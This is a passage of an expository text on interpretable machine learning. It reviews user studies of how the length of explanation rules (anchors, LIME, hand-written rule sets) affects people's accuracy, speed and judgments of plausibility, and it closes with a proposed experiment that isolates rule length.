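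The vocabulary, which contained 150 to 300 concepts depending on the model, is another source of uncertainty. If "stripe" isn't among them, no explanation can mention it, and several related concepts may appear in its place. A one-condition rule could then become a three-condition rule without any change in the model.

Even a single internal feature's label depends on who or what writes it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) compares two automatic descriptions of the same language-model feature, "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and "forever". The token was always "forever" in the examples that activated the feature most strongly. Someone with the first description would expect the feature to respond to "eternal" as well, but those examples give no reason to think it does.

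Long rules are harder to apply reliably when their conditions are unclear. Suppose a reader and the program agree 90% of the time on whether an image contains a given concept, and their disagreements on different concepts are independent. They will agree on both concepts in a two-concept rule 81% of the time, and on all three in a three-concept rule 73% of the time. If they agree on each condition 99% of the time, which is more realistic for a column in a table, they will agree on all three 97% of the time. Before adding a concept to a rule, it is worth having a few people label some new images and comparing their labels with the program's.

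## Testing whether people can use longer rules

Precision and coverage describe what happens when someone applies a rule correctly. Only tests with people can show how often they do that and whether extra conditions make it harder.

Different tests measure how accurately people apply a rule, how quickly they apply it or how convincing they find it. A change that improves one of these can worsen another. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and other researchers also measure the time people take. Plausibility is how likely people are to accept the model as an explanation. The same paper gives the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply this rule perfectly, but it doesn't fit what people know about the weather.

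### Students predicting a model from anchors

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student looked at ten of a model's predictions and then tried to predict its output on ten new cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing a second. Each student used anchors on one dataset and LIME on the other. The researchers asked the students to predict only if they were very confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know".

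In the table, precision is the share of the students' predictions that were right, and perceived coverage is the share of cases for which they made a prediction.

| Explanations seen | Income: precision | Income: perceived coverage | Income: seconds per case | Rearrest: precision | Rearrest: perceived coverage | Rearrest: seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
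| One LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| One anchor | 100% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| Two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

On the income data, students with one anchor were right every time they made a prediction, and they took less than half as long as students with LIME. They also made far fewer predictions. Multiplying precision by perceived coverage gives the rough share of all cases that each group got right, which was 43% with one anchor and 61% with one LIME explanation. But the LIME group was also wrong on 28% of cases.

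With two explanations, anchors no longer gave people an advantage in accuracy over LIME on the income data. Both groups were wrong on about 8% of cases, but the LIME group was right on 71% and the anchor group on 54%. The anchor group was still much faster. On the rearrest data, people predicted wrongly on about 2% of cases with two anchors, compared with 17% with two LIME explanations.

The students may not have kept strictly to the rules. With one anchor, they made predictions on 43.1% of the income cases, but in the tests with simulated users the average anchor for that dataset covered at most 10.7%. Either the students saw unusually broad anchors or they also made predictions on cases that the rule didn't cover. The sample is also small, since 43.1% fits 56 predictions out of 130 (13 students with ten cases each). Even if all 56 were independent, the lower 95% Wilson limit for a perfect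 score would be 93.6%.

Anchors did best when the students had to predict a model's answers to questions about two photographs. With one anchor, their predictions had a precision of 93% for the first photograph and 99% for the second, compared with 58% and 76% with LIME. For the first photograph, precision was slightly lower with LIME than with no explanation.

In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 thought they would be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but did better with anchors, so asking people about an explanation is a poor substitute for testing how well they use it.

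The study compares two formats, and we can't tell from it how much harder an extra condition makes a rule to use. The anchors had between one and five conditions, but Ribeiro and colleagues report a single average for all of them.

### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the size of the explanation and kept its format the same. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the answers of 367, after excluding those who failed the practice questions and six who took more than five minutes on a single question.

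Participants read sets of rules about what imaginary aliens like to eat, or which medicines suit them, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand. For example, a rule might be that if the alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny, it wants either spices or vegetables and grains. Participants then did three tasks: choose a suitable meal, check whether a suggested meal was suitable, and decide whether its suitability would change if one fact about the alien changed.

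The table shows how much each change added to the time people took when they answered correctly.

| Change to the rules | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in the output | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |

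New concepts had statistically significant effects in both settings, and repetition had none in either. Lage and colleagues write that the effects of lines and output terms were significant only for recipes, but their figures suggest this was true only for medicines.

The terms in the second row are part of the output, such as "spices" or "grains". An explanation rule usually has a one-word output, such as "approves", so 1.6 to 2.4 seconds isn't the time added by another condition joined by AND. Lage and colleagues chose to vary the output because people could scan the conditions quickly for the relevant facts but had to read the output in full. This suggests that an extra condition might add less time than an extra output term. But readers can only use scanning to find the line that might apply, and they have to check every condition in a rule to confirm that it does.

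Their pilot studies varied the number of input conditions joined by AND, but they don't report separate results for this. They list the number of lines and the length of the output among the things that affected response time, but not the length of the input. This is only a weak hint that a few extra conditions matter little, because they give no numbers.

No change to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. One reason is that the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over difficult questions instead of getting them wrong. Another is that the practice questions had already screened out many of the people most likely to make mistakes.

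More output terms may still reduce accuracy, as the estimates in both settings suggest. If someone is right 90% of the time with two terms, the estimates imply about 86% with five. The study was too small to distinguish a drop of this size from chance after correcting for the many comparisons.

In an earlier study by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues recruited 600 people, analysed data from 452 and tested only the task of checking a suggestion. Each extra line added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds, about three times as much as in the 2019 study, and accuracy fell slightly as the number of lines grew. Designers can reasonably expect longer explanations to take more time, but the two studies don't establish a fixed amount of time per line.

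The type of question mattered at least as much as the size of the rules. In the 2019 experiments on size, deciding whether a change of facts would matter took 14 to 21 seconds longer than choosing a meal. Increasing the rules from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds.

### Shorter rules with named concepts

Naming a group of conditions can shorten a rule. A bank could define a "steady applicant" as someone with no past default and two years in the job. The rule "high income, no past default, two years in the job" then becomes "high income, steady applicant", which has two conditions instead of three.

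In both studies, the researchers expected names like this to save time, but people were faster when the conditions were written out wherever they were needed. The difference was 12 to 15 seconds in the 2018 study and 8 to 13 seconds in the 2019 study.

This is partly because each definition adds a line, and the sets with named concepts had three extra lines on average. At the 2018 rate, three lines would take about 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the difference. At the 2019 rate, they would take only three or four seconds, so something else must have slowed people down. Lage and colleagues suggest that readers could answer from one long line when the conditions were written out, but needed two lines when the conditions had names, one to work out the concept and another to use it. Definitions may also make the rules harder to scan.

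The experiments used new concepts that people had to look up, and every question required all of them. A familiar name could still save time, since a loan officer who already knows what "steady applicant" means may not need the definition. Replacing two plain conditions with an unfamiliar term leaves fewer conditions but probably makes the rule slower to use for someone who sees it once.

### Skipping a condition

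A reader can stop as soon as one condition fails, so a long rule doesn't always take long to apply. If each condition is true for half of the cases, independently of the others, a reader checks an average of 1.5 conditions for a two-condition rule and 1.9 for a five-condition rule. If each is true for 90% of cases, the averages are 1.9 and 4.1. Long rules take the most work when they apply or nearly apply, which is when readers most need them.

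Readers can also make mistakes by overlooking a condition, and the effect depends on which one they miss. In the loan example, the rule "high income, no past default, two years in the job" has a precision of 98%. Someone who overlooks the last condition is using the two-condition rule "high income, no past default", which has a precision of 94%. Someone who overlooks "no past default" is using "high income, two years in the job", which has a precision of 89%. A reader who misses a condition in the longer rule can therefore make worse predictions than one who applies all of the shorter rule. If people tend to skip the end of a list, it makes sense to put the conditions that matter most for precision first.

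### Reading a rule and remembering it

People can't always look at the rule when they need it. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared decision-tree rules, lists of weights and a combination of the two in a study with 340 people and 27,600 trials. Participants predicted a model's output and tried to change that output by changing one feature of a case. One model classified wines and the other mushrooms.

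When people used rules, their predictions were significantly less accurate if they had to recall the rules instead of reading them. The drop was smaller with weights. Weights helped more with the wine model, whose features had a roughly linear effect, and rules helped more with the mushroom model, which was less linear. With either format, changing a model's output was harder than predicting it.

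In an earlier part of the project, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while they used the explanations. To follow a rule, the students found a feature, compared its value with the threshold and moved on to the next feature. If people check conditions one at a time, a longer rule should take longer to follow and leave more thresholds to remember. However, the experiment compares whole formats, so its main results don't measure the effect of adding one condition.

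Its review of earlier work also shows that one result favoring a format is weak evidence that the format is better in general. Anchors did better than LIME in the 2018 study, but a broader comparison found that LIME helped people predict a model's output more than rules did. The results seem to depend on the data and on the question people have to answer.

### Are longer rules more convincing?

Fürnkranz and colleagues varied the number of conditions joined by AND, but they measured how plausible people found the rules rather than whether people could use them. The rules came from data on traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. These rules describe the world, so the results may not fully apply to rules that describe a model.

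Participants saw a short and a long rule for the same subject and rated which was more plausible on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The researchers paired rules that covered similar numbers of examples and, in most pairs, were about equally accurate. They didn't show participants the coverage or accuracy figures. They also picked subjects that people could understand but couldn't reliably judge a rule's correctness in.

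The project collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people in five experiments, including 1,002 judgments in the experiment on length. The table shows the correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it. A positive correlation means people tended to prefer the longer rule, and zero means no relationship.

| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Correlation (Kendall's τ) | p-value |
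|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of life | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

People showed no preference for shorter rules on any subject, and they preferred longer ones for quality of life and mushrooms. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it is based on only ten pairs, so a few unusual rules could strongly affect it.

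Two rules from the mushroom data show why a longer rule can look better. The first classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has a foul odour. It covers 2,160 mushrooms and has no exceptions. The second has five conditions, on the veil, the gills, the ring, the stalk and bruising. It covers 2,192 mushrooms, also without exceptions. Fürnkranz and colleagues find rules like the second more convincing because they describe the mushroom in more detail. But for someone who only wants to know whether a mushroom is poisonous, the second rule requires five checks instead of one and covers only 32 more mushrooms.

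The content of the conditions also matters. In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people how relevant individual conditions were. On most topics, people preferred rules whose conditions were rated more relevant, and the relevance of a rule's most relevant condition usually predicted their preference better than the average relevance of its conditions. A longer rule has more chances to include something convincing. If each condition has a 20% chance of seeming relevant to a reader, a rule with five conditions has a 67% chance of containing at least one that does, even if none of them improves the rule's precision.

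### The conjunction fallacy

Adding detail can make a statement seem more likely. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983, participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer.

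This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two statements *B* and *F*,

$$\Pr(B \text{ AND } F) \le \Pr(B)$$

Judging the longer description to be more probable is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman explain it by the representativeness heuristic, which is judging how probable something is by how well it matches a typical example. Linda's description sounds like that of a feminist, so the answer that mentions feminism seems to fit her better.

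For explanation rules, the inequality applies to coverage, not precision. Someone who expects "high income, no past default" to be right more often than "high income" is correct and isn't committing the fallacy.

An extra condition can make a rule sound better without making it more precise. Suppose the bank adds "owns a car" to "high income, no past default", and the model's approval rate is the same for applicants with and without a car. The longer rule may sound more like a description of a good borrower, but it applies to fewer people and is no more precise. Readers in a study of plausibility could still rate it higher, even though the extra condition only gives them more to check.

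### Misreading "and"

Some people may prefer longer rules because they misunderstand the word "and". In everyday English, "he invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited people from both groups, not just colleagues who are also friends. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that every extra condition makes it apply to more cases.

In the loan example, 400 applicants have a high income, 40 have a guarantor, and ten have both. The rule "high income and has a guarantor" therefore covers ten applicants, but a reader who takes "and" to mean that either condition is enough would apply it to 430.

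Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this explanation by adding screening questions in which one rule had conditions that could never be true together. To pass, people had to notice this and prefer the other rule. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules about quality of life disappeared, with the correlation falling from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms it fell only from 0.37 to 0.28, so misreading "and" can't be the whole explanation.

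The screening questions also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the opening quiz rose from 11% to 31% for quality of life and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The people who passed may have been more careful readers. Still, these failure rates are a reason to avoid joining conditions with only "and" in rules for the public. A list introduced by "The model approves if all of these are true" is harder to misunderstand.

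### Precision without the number of cases

Showing people the evidence for a rule doesn't necessarily correct their judgment. In another experiment on the film rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed participants how many films each rule covered and what percentage of the time it was right. Participants tended to prefer the rule with the higher percentage, with a correlation of 0.24, but the number of films covered had no significant effect.

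In one pair, the shorter rule predicted bad ratings for English-language films and was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%. The longer rule added the condition that the film came out in 2010 and was right for 29 of 55 films, or 53%. The difference of one percentage point is negligible given the Wilson intervals, which run from 49% to 55% for the shorter rule and from 40% to 65% for the longer one.

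Readers who ignore the number of cases will tend to prefer long rules, which often have a higher measured precision based on fewer cases. Giving readers both the precision and the number of cases may therefore not be enough. It is better to show the lower limit of the Wilson interval for precision first, which here is higher for the shorter rule.

### Why studies of size disagree

Fürnkranz and colleagues also review earlier studies, which had mixed results. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently with larger models, though the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. In 2016, Piltaver and colleagues found a clear relationship between the size of decision trees and their difficulty.

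In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson had 100 students compare models. The students considered larger models more understandable for employment data, which they were expected to know something about, but preferred smaller ones for less familiar data about contact lenses. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations that showed the weight of every feature.

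These results are easier to reconcile if we separate how people performed from what they preferred. Huysmans and Piltaver gave people tasks, and larger models made the tasks harder. Allahyari, Lavesson and Kononenko asked for opinions, and people who knew the subject often wanted more detail. An expert may reject a short rule because it omits facts they consider important, even if the model doesn't use those facts.

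In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) found in a user study that people preferred shorter explanations. The paper covers problems such as scheduling meetings, where a user might ask why a meeting isn't at another time and the explanation lists the costs of both options.

In an example from the same paper, the chosen option has a total cost of 2, while the alternative has costs of 2 and 3, for a total of 5. The cost of 3 is already higher than the chosen option's total, so a shorter explanation can omit the other cost and still show that the alternative is worse. An extra cost in this list only repeats a point already made, while an extra condition in a rule about mushrooms adds a new detail, which may be why people's preferences differed. Costs in a list are also not conditions that someone has to apply to a new case, so the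 study doesn't show how long an explanation rule should be.

### Is there a maximum length?

None of these experiments supports a particular maximum rule length. Huysmans and colleagues propose that models stop being useful in practice beyond some level of complexity, but that level probably depends on the reader and the task. The students in the anchors study did well with rules of up to five conditions, but the researchers didn't test longer ones.

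Lage and colleagues mention George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. A reader who can see a rule checks its conditions one at a time and doesn't need to hold them all in memory, so the argument doesn't imply that rules should have at most seven conditions. An item in memory can also be a group. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA than one by one. The limit is more relevant when people have to apply a rule from memory, but even then the number of conditions they can remember depends on how well the conditions fit together.

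### A test that isolates rule length

To measure the effect of length, an experiment has to change the number of conditions and keep everything else the same. This is hard with real rules, because adding a condition also changes coverage, usually changes precision, and introduces a feature that people may find more or less convincing. A first test should therefore use invented rules:

1. Invent a machine that sorts parcels using 12 yes/no features, such as whether the parcel has a red label. Show all 12 for every parcel, so that longer rules don't come with more data.
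2. Write rules with one, two, four and eight conditions that all have the output "accept". Tell participants that the rules have no exceptions. Assign the features to the rules at random, and use the same layout each time.
3. For each parcel, ask whether the machine will accept it, will reject it, or whether the rule doesn't tell. If a condition fails, the right answer is that the rule doesn't tell. People who answer "reject" have misunderstood what the rule covers.
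4. Choose parcels so that each rule applies to half of them. The other half should fail exactly one condition, in a random position.
5. Let half of the participants see the rule while they answer, and have the others study it first and answer from memory.
6. Pay everyone the same amount and put no limit on time. Run a second version with a time limit, since difficulty may affect only speed when people can take as long as they like.
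7. Include practice questions on the meaning of "and", but report the results for everyone as well as for those who pass.

The fourth step prevents people from scoring well without reading the rule. If each feature were true for a random half of the parcels, an eight-condition rule would apply to only one parcel in 256, and someone who always answered that they couldn't tell from the rule would be right 99.6% of the time.

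It also gives a prediction to compare with the response times. Someone who checks conditions in order and stops at the first failure looks at all *k* conditions when the rule applies and at an average of (*k* + 1)/2 when it doesn't. Over all parcels, the average is (3*k* + 1)/4, or 1.75 conditions for a two-condition rule and 6.25 for an eight-condition one. If response times rise much less than predicted and errors increase, people are probably skipping conditions.

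To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% at the 5% significance level, a test needs about 435 answers at each rule length. If each person gives ten answers at each length, each version of the test needs at least 44 people. About 100 per version would be safer, because one person's answers tend to be similar and some people will drop out.

The researcher needs to ask about plausibility separately, after the main task. The researcher can ask how convincing each rule is, then show a rule next to a version with one more condition and ask which applies to more parcels. Adding a condition can never make a rule apply to more parcels. If the people who choose the longer version also find long rules more convincing, part of that preference probably comes from misjudging how many parcels the rules cover.

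A second experiment can use real rules to test whether the extra precision is worth the extra reading. For the loan model, each participant would get one of the three rules from the earlier table and predict the model's output on new applications. On 1,000 applications, a reader who follows the two-condition rule perfectly, and makes no prediction when it doesn't apply, would be right 235 times and wrong 15 times. With the three-condition rule, the same reader would be right 147 times and wrong three times. Real readers will do worse, and the researcher can compare how far each group falls short. If people with the three-condition rule made 20 wrong predictions per 1,000 applications instead of three, they would make fewer right predictions and more wrong ones than a perfect reader of the two-condition rule.
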